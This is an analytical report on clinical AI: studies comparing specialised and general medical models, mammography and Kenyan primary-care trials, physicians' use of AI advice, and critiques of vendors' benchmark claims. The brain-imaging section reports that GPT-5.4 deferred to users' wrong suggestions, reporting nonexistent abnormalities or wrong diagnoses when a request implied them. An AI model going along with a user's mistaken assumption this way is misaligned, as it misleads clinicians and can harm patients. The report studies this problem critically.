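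### Predicting what happens to a patient

In November 2025, about seven months before the Nature Medicine study, Eric Oermann's group at NYU Langone posted a paper whose title suggests the opposite conclusion, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It describes Lang1, a family of small language models that the group trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's patient records and 627 billion tokens of web text. The main version has one billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, the largest general model in the comparison.

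Each model received a clinical note and a multiple-choice question. Four of the five tasks were to predict whether the patient would die during the stay or return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge, how long the stay would last, and whether the insurer would refuse to pay. The fifth was to estimate a standard score of chronic illness. All the test notes were from 2024, after the training data ended.

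The team measured performance with the AUROC. For readmission, this is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who didn't. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Without further training, the models did well only at predicting deaths, where the best reached 94.2%. On the other four tasks, scores ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%, even though the models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The team then fine-tuned Lang1 on older notes labelled with the outcomes, including 362,259 notes for readmission. The fine-tuned Lang1 beat the best model without such training by 1.66 points at predicting deaths and 23.66 points at predicting insurance denials.

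In that comparison, only Lang1 received examples of the right answers. A fairer comparison is with a general Llama model of about the same size, which the team fine-tuned on the same notes.

| Task | Lang1 before fine-tuning | Lang1 after fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 48% | 77% | 72% |
| Death in hospital | 56% | 96% | 95% |
| Length of stay | 55% | 77% | 73% |
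| Chronic illness score | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| Insurance denial | 43% | 87% | 85% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labelled outcomes, which raised Lang1's scores by 22 to 44 points. Its lead over the fine-tuned Llama was only one to five points. (The paper's summary gives a lead of 3.64 to 6.75 points over fine-tuned general models, which is hard to reconcile with the one-point lead in predicting deaths.) Lang1's early training on hospital notes mattered more when labels were scarce. In predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital, with less than a tenth as many labelled notes, the fine-tuned Lang1 scored 67.7% and the fine-tuned Llama 58.3%.

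Local records help because these outcomes depend on local facts. Suppose an admission note describes a 74-year-old man with heart failure and poor kidney function. A general model has learned from textbooks that such patients often return to hospital. But his risk of returning also depends on how soon the hospital's heart clinic can see him, and his risk of an insurance denial depends on his insurer's rules and how the hospital's staff document his care. Finding these patterns requires matching thousands of old notes with what happened next.

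Even with the notes in its training data, Lang1 scored near or below chance throughout its early training, when it learned only to predict the next word. An admission note doesn't record whether the insurer later paid, so a model can become very good at continuing such notes without learning to predict denials.

General language knowledge still helps, according to *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), which adapted general models to patients' coded histories of diagnoses and treatments. A model performed substantially worse when each event's plain-language description was replaced with a bare code. However, general knowledge was not enough without adaptation to patient records.

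Jiang's study may understate what general models can do, for two reasons. The team couldn't get probabilities from GPT-4o, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers. Two patients with predicted risks of 2% and 6% would often both get ten answers of "no", which makes them impossible to rank. In fine-tuning, the team also cut every note to its first 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, although the average discharge note has about 1,000. A current general model could take in the whole note and much of the earlier record.

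Training the main version of Lang1 cost about $180,000, which Jiang and colleagues consider affordable for a large health system. A hospital with plenty of labelled records could get most of the benefit for much less by fine-tuning a free general model.

### Subspecialty care

Two studies of specialised systems took place in hospital departments, but only one of them used a general model for comparison.

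*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with and without AMIE, an experimental Google system that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team adapted AMIE to inherited heart-muscle diseases by refining its answers with specialists' feedback on just nine cases, and by adding search and a step in which the system criticises its own draft. In an earlier version of the project, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), the team used the nine cases to improve the prompts and the way the system produced its answers, without further fine-tuning.

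For each of 107 past patients, one general cardiologist wrote an assessment with AMIE's help and another wrote one without it. Subspecialists compared the two without knowing which one AMIE had helped with. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The assisted cardiologists did better on management plans and further tests, but not significantly better on diagnosis.

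This is good evidence that AMIE helped the cardiologists write better assessments, but not that specialisation was the reason. No cardiologist in the trial worked with ordinary Gemini, which might have helped nearly as much. O'Sullivan and colleagues contrast their result with weaker ones from earlier studies of non-specialised models, but a comparison across studies can't isolate the effect of specialisation.

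Some of AMIE's errors also had little to do with cardiology. The system received test reports without their dates, and in one case it treated two measurements of the heart's pumping function as contradictory and suggested that one was wrong. Both were right, but they differed because the patient had received treatment between the tests. A general model given the dates could have avoided this mistake more easily than a specialised model without them.

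The neurosurgery study did include a general model. In *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*, Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues (2025) built CNS-Obsidian, a 34-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. They trained an open general model first on general medical material and then on questions and cases from nearly 24,000 neurosurgical journal articles. Oermann was again the senior author.

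From August to November 2024, neurosurgery staff at NYU Langone could enter an image and a one-line summary after seeing a patient, and get a list of possible diagnoses. For each case, software randomly chose either the specialised model CNS-Obsidian or the general-purpose GPT-4o, and users didn't know which one had answered. They rated 40.6% of CNS-Obsidian's lists as helpful, compared with 57.9% of GPT-4o's. CNS-Obsidian's list included the correct diagnosis in 59.4% of cases, and GPT-4o's did in 65.8%.

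Neither difference was statistically significant, but that does not show that the specialised model is non-inferior, as Alyakin and colleagues claim, especially with only 70 chats. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in helpfulness runs from about 40 points worse than GPT-4o to about 6 points better. The specialised model could therefore have been much less helpful, and the trial provides no sign that it was more helpful.

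GPT-4o had an advantage on accuracy because it wrote longer lists of diagnoses. A larger share of the diagnoses CNS-Obsidian listed were correct (16.9% versus 10.7%). But on 950 neurosurgery exam questions with images, CNS-Obsidian scored 46.8% and GPT-4o 65.7%. The team suspects that GPT-4o had already seen some of these questions in training. Another likely reason for the gap is CNS-Obsidian's low score before specialised training (39.8%), which the training raised by only seven points.

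### Brain scans and tissue samples

The clearest win over a recent general model is in brain imaging. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained Neuro-VL on nearly a million MRI and CT examinations, each with a radiologist's report, from about 450,000 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's image component, trained on these scans, passes its output to Qwen3-8B, a small general language model.

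The team tested Neuro-VL on 31,975 questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it represented. The scans came from later Michigan patients and 24 public datasets. Neuro-VL beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 16 of 17 categories, by 15.9 percentage points on average. On children's scans, it scored 89.2%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4.

In another test, the researchers gave both models normal scans and varied the wording of the request. The table shows how often each model avoided reporting a significant abnormality that wasn't there.

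| What the request assumed | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| An abnormality | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| An abnormality in a named place | 97.3% | 51.4% |

A similar test used scans showing a brain tumour or a stroke. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 99.6% when the request named the correct diagnosis, but 44.5% when it named a wrong one. Neuro-VL's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. GPT-5.4 evidently relied heavily on what the user had said, which could be dangerous when a referring doctor's suspicion is wrong. Neuro-VL's training included examples of correcting false assumptions. Developers could train a general model the same way, so this part of the lead may not depend on the private scans.

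Training on medical images does not reliably produce such results. In the same study, NeuroVFM, an earlier model for brain scans, trailed Neuro-VL by 23 points on average and GPT-5.4 by about seven. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) likewise found Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat the most balanced across its brain-imaging tasks. Google's small medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B scored only 0.503 out of 1 at identifying the direction from which a scan showed the brain, a task that several general models performed almost perfectly.

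The evidence is also mixed in pathology, where specialists examine tissue under a microscope. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) tested how far models' answers depend on the image. A model may answer correctly without using the image if, for example, the question mentions a smoker's lung biopsy, which already hints at cancer. Models tuned for pathology did not consistently depend on the image more than general ones. Answering correctly was also not reliably associated with finding the relevant part of the tissue.

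### Mammograms

General models still seem weak at mammography, where the signs of cancer can be faint. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) calls them "not yet a substitute for purpose-built AI" there, even though it reports that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points on tasks that combined text and images. Greater general ability did not help on several mammogram collections, where GPT-5 scored slightly lower than its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini.

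*Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* used mammograms from people who later had a biopsy. ChatGPT found more of the cancers than the radiologists did, but also flagged many harmless findings and was only moderately accurate at identifying the correct breast.

Detecting more disease is of little use if a model flags almost everyone. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, a study of dental X-rays, gives an extreme example. ChatGPT-5 flagged 87.5% of diseased cases (its sensitivity) but cleared only 12.5% of healthy ones (its specificity). It therefore flagged healthy and diseased cases at the same rate, so its verdicts gave no information about which patients had the disease. Neither this study nor the one on ChatGPT-5.2 tested a specialised system on the same images, so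 they show a weakness of general models but don't show how a specialised tool would compare.

The evidence is much stronger for a dedicated system used in mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram.

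In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, the detection rate was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

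The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. The AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 80 or so extra cancers found with AI would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Radiologists would presumably have found some of them at the next round, and others might never have caused harm. Earlier detection may still help, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics.

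MASAI compared radiologists using a dedicated AI system with radiologists working without one. It did not test a general-purpose model, so it can't show whether Gemini or GPT would have done worse. But it does show how much evidence researchers can gather for a narrow tool. The system assessed one kind of image, and the researchers could wait to see which women developed cancer. None of the three comparisons on physicians' questions followed patients.

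Such proof is rare even in radiology. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) included 21 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. Eighteen tested AI for specific image tasks, and three tested generative models, which did not match specialists on complex tasks. None of the 21 studies measured patients' outcomes.

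A good result can also depend on local conditions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's dedicated mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers found over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, with slightly lower specificity. (The long follow-up includes many later cancers, so these percentages are not comparable with Sweden's.) But when the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, they had to reset the score at which it flagged a mammogram, because the new mammograms differed too much from the old ones.

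### Where are general models catching up?

The successful systems had large amounts of relevant private data and a well-defined target. Lang1's developers knew which patients had returned, and Neuro-VL's developers had a radiologist's report for every scan. CNS-Obsidian's developers had journal articles, which are a much less direct record of what a doctor sees and what turns out to be wrong with the patient. Companies such as OpenEvidence hold millions of physicians' questions, but a question doesn't show which answer would have been best for the patient. Private data also doesn't guarantee success, because developers still have to build a good model from it.

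General models have improved quickly at some of these tasks. On Japan's radiology board examination, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision (November 2023) scored 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) scored 70%. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then reached board level. The researchers also asked the questions without the images. Including the images helped Gemini 3 Pro and, modestly, the Claude models, but did not significantly help GPT-5.1. A high exam score can therefore come mostly from medical knowledge in the text.

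Progress is just as uneven on wrist fractures. In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 99.6% of fractures, Claude Opus 4.6 93.2% and ChatGPT 5.3 72.0%. A specialised tool could hardly detect more fractures than Gemini, but it could still outperform it by raising fewer false alarms. A hospital could not assume that another general-purpose model would do as well as Gemini.

On some tasks, the gap was already small. The best general model without local training was less than two points behind Lang1 at predicting deaths, probably because an admission note usually shows how ill the patient is. GPT-5.4 was also closer to Neuro-VL at describing changes between two brain scans (81.6% versus 87.5%). OpenAI has since released newer models, which may have narrowed the gap further.

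Insurance denials are harder for general models because even a larger model with better medical knowledge would lack the hospital's billing history. It could catch up if the hospital included past cases in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, but either would make it a specialised system.

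## Does access to a better tool improve physicians' decisions and patients' health?

A good answer helps a patient only if a physician asks the question, reads the answer, accepts the right parts of it and acts on them. Much of a tool's advantage can be lost at these steps. Suppose physicians working alone would leave out something essential, such as an urgent referral, for 200 of every 1,000 patients. The figures in this table are invented.

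| | Weaker tool | Better tool | Weaker tool, advice accepted more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician consults the tool | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tool recommends the missing step | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Physician adds it to the plan | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Omissions corrected per 1,000 patients | 51 | 57 | 82 |

The better tool recommends the missing step ten percentage points more often, but this corrects only six more omissions per 1,000 patients. Getting physicians to accept more of the weaker tool's good advice corrects 31 more per 1,000. Clinical tools outperformed general models on NOHARM, but the difference in patients' care could likewise be smaller.

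### What did physicians do with GPT-5.4?

The NOHARM team also ran a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 as an assistant, and two with any resource they liked. Each physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The team varied the order of the conditions because a physician could learn something from GPT-5.4 and apply it in a later case without AI. The benchmark's automated grader scored the 606 plans.

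Physicians wrote significantly better plans with AI assistance than with conventional resources, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. The chat records show that physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all its suggestions to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, so the physicians must have thought of useful actions that the model missed.

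Many physicians hardly used the AI. They were allowed to use it for 404 plans but wrote roughly 160 of those without any AI. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 typically sent it a single message, but physicians who sent more messages did not write better plans.

The grader's strictness about implied steps probably exaggerates the gap between physicians and AI systems, because a busy physician is more likely than a language model to leave obvious steps unwritten. It could also exaggerate the benefit of AI assistance, because a physician who copies a checklist from GPT-5.4 gets credit even for steps they would have taken anyway.

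Adding every suggestion would also cost money, which NOHARM doesn't measure because its experts rated only medical harm to the patient. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. The paediatrician Joel Selanikio, who prefers OpenEvidence to general models, told Spichak that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

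An earlier trial with 50 physicians was more discouraging. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Epocrates also describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Working together improved results when the people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, the pair typically did worse than the AI alone. NOHARM fits this pattern, since its physicians gained from GPT-5.4 but didn't score as high as the best systems.

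### Why can't the free choice of tool settle which is best?

OpenEvidence announced in July 2026 that when physicians in the NOHARM study could use any resource, they used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their plans and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other external chatbots for 19.8%. This part of the study had 202 plans, so the shares are about 45 and 40 plans. Each physician wrote two plans, so three physicians choosing differently could have reversed the order.

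The team also compared the scores of plans written with different resources, but this comparison can't show which tool helped more. Physicians may open OpenEvidence to confirm a treatment they already have in mind, and ChatGPT when they are stuck. The OpenEvidence plans would then score higher even if the two tools were equally good. More careful physicians may also prefer one of the tools. And physicians could name several resources for one plan, so its score can count towards more than one tool.

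To compare the tools' effects, researchers have to assign them at random. Veeva's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs Standard Engines* describes a trial that plans to randomly assign 56 internal medicine residents and attending physicians to OpenEvidence or ChatGPT. Each uses the assigned tool to solve cases from real patient encounters in a 90-minute video session, and scorers who don't know which tool was used grade the responses. Syfrah, a site that lists registered trials, gives 30 December 2025 as the completion date, but no results appear to have been published.

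The trial is also small. With 28 physicians per group and a standard deviation of 15 points in their scores, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points. It would probably miss a smaller difference, which could still matter to patients.

### Automation bias

Physicians can also lose a tool's benefit through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

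The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. But the trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from the errors with the benefit of correct suggestions. Measuring the harm alone would have required a third group without AI.

Physicians don't seem to discount advice just because it comes from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human. This makes distrust of AI a less likely reason for the unused suggestions in NOHARM. However, epocrates cites research in which people, especially experts, often resisted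 advice from algorithms. Physicians may also treat a finished consultation note differently from a chat window they have to open themselves.

Equal trust in AI and human advice is only useful if physicians can tell good advice from bad. The physician quoted in the title of *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, an interview study by Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), described doing this by checking the advice against what they already knew. This check works best in a physician's own field.

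Suppose a tool answers four in 100 questions incorrectly, and physicians notice three-quarters of the errors in their own field but only a quarter of those outside it. They would then miss one error per 100 questions in their own field and three per 100 outside it. Many of the questions physicians ask OpenEvidence are outside their own field.

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, is more optimistic. He told Palmer that doctors begin with questions they can already answer, use their expertise to judge how far to trust the tool, and then branch out. But a tool that is reliable on a cardiologist's familiar questions may be less reliable on a rare skin disease, where the cardiologist might not notice a mistake.

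Physicians may still have reason to use AI outside their specialty, because they are also more likely to be wrong there without help. GPT-5.4 improved the generalists' plans in NOHARM, whose questions were all meant for specialists. The benefit and the risk of using AI are probably both largest on such questions.

Veeva's *OpenEvidence Safety and Comparative Efficacy of Four LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a registered study of how residents' conclusions change after they check a second source. The residents put questions from their own clinical work to OpenEvidence and state a conclusion. They then consult a standard resource such as PubMed or UpToDate and state a final conclusion. If the two conclusions differ, the second source may have prevented or introduced an error.

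### The Kenyan clinics

The most direct evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians in its studies are clinical officers, who see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do in the United States. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what clinicians enter in a patient's record and point out possible mistakes.

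Penda first used decision trees that displayed reminders for some common conditions, but these couldn't cover the variety of patients its clinicians saw. It then used an early assistant built on a language model, which it reworked to step in at key decisions without causing alert fatigue, where clinicians start to ignore warnings because there are too many. The resulting tool uses a general-purpose model in a workflow designed for this use. Clinicians don't have to decide to ask for its help, a step at which physicians in the NOHARM study often lost the benefit of AI.

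In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda and OpenAI compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in 30 of every 100 visits, those with it would make one in about 25 of every 100. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they later reported feeling better. OpenAI helped run this study of its own model, so independent confirmation would be useful.

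A larger team tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in the summer of 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to the record system with AI Consult and 51 to the same system without it. Because they assigned clinicians instead of patients, no clinician had to switch the tool on and off between visits. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

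The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by a panel of experts. It occurred in 2.2% of visits with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD, a medical education site. The clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and treatment plans, but in this trial that did not measurably improve patients' health.

The trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, though. If the groups were about the same size, the two rates correspond to roughly 107 and 97 failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 0.8 points more, and it would be wider if it accounted for patients sharing clinicians. AI Consult could therefore have prevented a fifth of treatment failures or increased them by two-fifths.

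Even if failures fell by 16%, as diagnostic errors did in the earlier study, a trial would need about 28,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is nearly six times as many as this trial had, and the estimate assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others.

Better care may also have benefits that a two-week follow-up misses. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover soon whatever the clinician does. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have missed the heart defect on another day, and credits AI Consult. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Without the referral, the child might well have seemed fine for 14 days, so the trial was unlikely to count a benefit like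 this. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

The control group may have benefited from AI too. Penda's clinics had used earlier versions of the tool, and clinicians who had learned from its corrections would have kept that knowledge when they worked without it. The difference between the groups would then be smaller than the tool's full effect.

Neither study compared AI Consult with ChatGPT in a browser or with a product such as OpenEvidence, so they can't show whether the workflow was worth building. The results may also not apply to American hospitals. A researcher quoted by the University of Birmingham cautions that the findings still need evaluation in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. An American physician who makes fewer of the mistakes that AI Consult catches would gain less from it.

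### How could researchers measure patient outcomes?

No published study appears to have linked the American products OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or Doximity Ask to better or worse health for patients. Spichak reported in July 2026 that such data were lacking, and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi said there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems would improve patients' outcomes.

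The physician Adam Rodman doubts that outcomes are the right test for OpenEvidence and UpToDate. He sees them as reference materials, which people don't necessarily expect to affect outcomes. That description fits looking up a drug dose, but it is less convincing when a physician asks which treatment to choose for a particular patient, because a wrong answer could directly affect that patient.

Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, suggested to Palmer that researchers track the patients of large numbers of doctors with and without access to language models. Nadler proposed natural experiments, which would compare health systems that happened to adopt different tools. He suggested measuring readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths.

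Suppose readmissions fall from 15.0% to 14.2% at hospitals that adopt OpenEvidence, and from 15.0% to 14.7% at hospitals that adopt UpToDate Expert AI. The first group improved by 0.8 percentage points and the second by 0.3, so OpenEvidence's estimated advantage is 0.5 points. That estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed equally with the same tool. If the first group also hired more nurses to call patients after discharge, that could account for the whole difference. Ethan Goh, who directs the research network behind NOHARM, told Palmer that such a study was possible but would have to control for many confounding factors like this.

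US physicians can use OpenEvidence for free on their own phones, so many doctors at a hospital that buys only UpToDate will still use it. Comparing hospitals by the tool they buy would therefore probably underestimate any real difference between the tools. Researchers would need records of which tool each physician consulted, and the companies hold those records.

Randomisation would control for confounding better. A health system that plans to introduce a tool at 40 clinics could draw lots for the order, instead of letting managers choose it, and compare the clinics that already have the tool with those still waiting. Every clinic would eventually get it. To compare two products, the system could randomly assign half the clinics to each. Either comparison would still need many patients, because physicians consult an AI tool for few medical decisions, and even fewer decisions lead to a readmission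 or a death.

Jonathan Chen of Stanford, a senior author of the NOHARM study, objects that "the technology moves faster than RCTs [randomised controlled trials] can finish". The Kenyan trial supports his point. PATH (2025) announced it in March 2025, and by the time the results came out more than a year later, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o several times. But enrolment took only 12 weeks, and each patient's follow-up took two more. Most of the delay came after that, so faster analysis and an early preprint could have made the results available sooner.

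Researchers can also test access to a product, including any updates its maker releases during the trial. The result would be an average over several versions, just as physicians who use the product for a year would use several versions. If researchers record the date of every answer, they can check whether the effect changed after a major update, although each period would include fewer patients.

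Some trial results will also remain useful after the model tested has been replaced. For example, how often a missed diagnosis leads to treatment failure within two weeks depends on the disease and the patient, not on the version of GPT. A large trial that measured this could help researchers estimate how a newer model's lower error rate would affect patients, without running a full trial for every release.

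## How do companies' claims compare with the measurements?

Nobody has shown that OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or Doximity Ask improves patients' health, so companies in this market advertise exam scores, rankings and popularity. The numbers are mostly genuine, but the scores often come from a different model than the one physicians use, and a product can rank first by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

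### Perfect exam scores

In August 2025, OpenEvidence announced that its AI had scored 100% on the US Medical Licensing Examination, up from 90% two years earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*. In the company's own evaluation, GPT-5 scored 97%. The next month, the NYU Langone team tested OpenEvidence through its website on 500 MedQA questions, which are written in the style of the same examination. OpenEvidence answered 89.6% correctly, and GPT-5 answered 96.2%.

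GPT-5 did about equally well on both tests, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain OpenEvidence's ten-point drop. Most likely, the company and the NYU team tested different models. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had spent six months improving its technology and training a more advanced reasoning model. The company announced the score together with a free explanation model for medical students. The website that physicians used may well have run on a faster, weaker model.

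On 3 September 2026, OpenEvidence described its Darwin model as the "first AI model in history" to get a perfect score on MedQA, according to Fierce Healthcare. TechTarget gives the scores on 660 questions. The last column below gives the result of McNemar's test, which the NYU team also used. It shows how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven between two equally good models.

| Model | Score | Questions missed | Probability by chance |
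|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence Darwin | 100% | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 | 0.03 |

OpenEvidence's lead over Claude is two questions, which is too small to show that it is more accurate. A model that misses two questions in every 660 on average would still get a perfect score on about one set of 660 in seven. Even the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.09). MedQA's standard English test set has 1,273 questions, so it also matters how OpenEvidence chose its 660. Excluding questions with faulty answer keys would be sensible, but when scores are this close, a few exclusions can change which model comes first.

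Most physicians can't use Darwin, which is a research preview for institutions and researchers who apply for access. The default model is Osler. *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence published scores only for Darwin, one of four models it released the same day. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company has promised to bring Darwin's capabilities to the models clinicians use. Darwin's perfect score is evidence of what OpenEvidence can build, but the company would need to publish scores for Osler to support claims about how well its ordinary service answers questions.

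The announcement is also hard to reconcile with the company's argument in June, when general-purpose models beat it on MedQA. In a post that Kucharski quotes, OpenEvidence objected that those models had already been exposed to the questions. If that objection was valid, it also applies to Darwin, because the questions had been public for years when the company built that model.

OpenEvidence doesn't appear to have explained the change. It came closest in its September blog post, quoted by TechTarget, where it cautioned that benchmarks test models without a human in the loop. The company wrote that an answer is good "if it helps a physician make a better decision", and credited this standard to the study by Feng and colleagues, in which OpenEvidence had performed best. The standard is sensible, but Feng's physicians only compared finished answers and didn't use them to make decisions, so the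 study can't show that OpenEvidence meets it.

Wolters Kluwer, which makes UpToDate Expert AI, has been more consistent. In May 2026, before any of the summer's comparisons came out, Wolters Kluwer (2026) argued that licensing-style exams and user ratings don't measure what happens when a clinician relies on an answer, and called for evaluations of the responses clinicians read. The argument is largely right, though it also suits the company, whose tool had come last on MedQA in the NYU preprint. When the NYU team's physicians later read and rated such responses, they gave UpToDate the lowest average, and the company objected to that test as well.

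### Two companies in first place

AMBOSS and Doximity both announced in July 2026 that they had come first in NOHARM. Both may be right, because they used different parts of the study.

AMBOSS based its claims on the main automated test, in which the researchers sent 1,100 versions of the cases through an API. Its headline claim was that it "ranks #1 again", and it called its search agent LiSA "the most accurate and complete clinical AI in the benchmark". LiSA's F1 score of 86.15% and severe-error rate of 2.9% support the ranking, but not the claim that LiSA is better than its rivals. Wu and colleagues detected no significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools. Scores also varied across the three prompts they tested, and AMBOSS doesn't say which prompt produced its figure.

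The word "again" refers to the benchmark's first version, when AMBOSS announced that LiSA had ranked highest among 31 systems. Two first places are better evidence than one, but if the four tools tested in July were equally good, LiSA would still have had a one-in-four chance of ranking first among them.

AMBOSS also drew a conclusion from the randomised part of the study, writing that clinicians who use "high-quality AI support effectively" outperform those who use none. The AI that the researchers supplied was GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, so its success is weak evidence for buying a purpose-built tool.

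Doximity claims in a press release, which quotes Mullie, its head of medical AI, that Doximity Ask "ranked first among all AI systems evaluated" on the "real-world clinical sample". The NOHARM paper has no sample by that name. However, according to a note to editors, the accompanying chart shows F1 scores from "before the cases and answers were made public" on 16 June. The claim therefore appears to refer to the manual test of the products' websites in April and May, in which the products were asked for answers of about 200 words.

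Doximity has a reasonable case for preferring this test, since physicians use the website and not the API. But Wu and colleagues call it exploratory, and the chart shows only "the top U.S. models", which would exclude the German company AMBOSS, so it can't show which system ranks first overall.

Doximity's wording changed over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | How Doximity described the result |
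|---|---|
| 15 July, blog | Ask "outperformed OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5" and other models |
| July, press release | Ask "ranked first among all AI systems evaluated" on one sample |
| August, quarterly results | Ask was "the top-performing U.S.-based model" |
| 19 October, blog | Ask "outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5" and other models |

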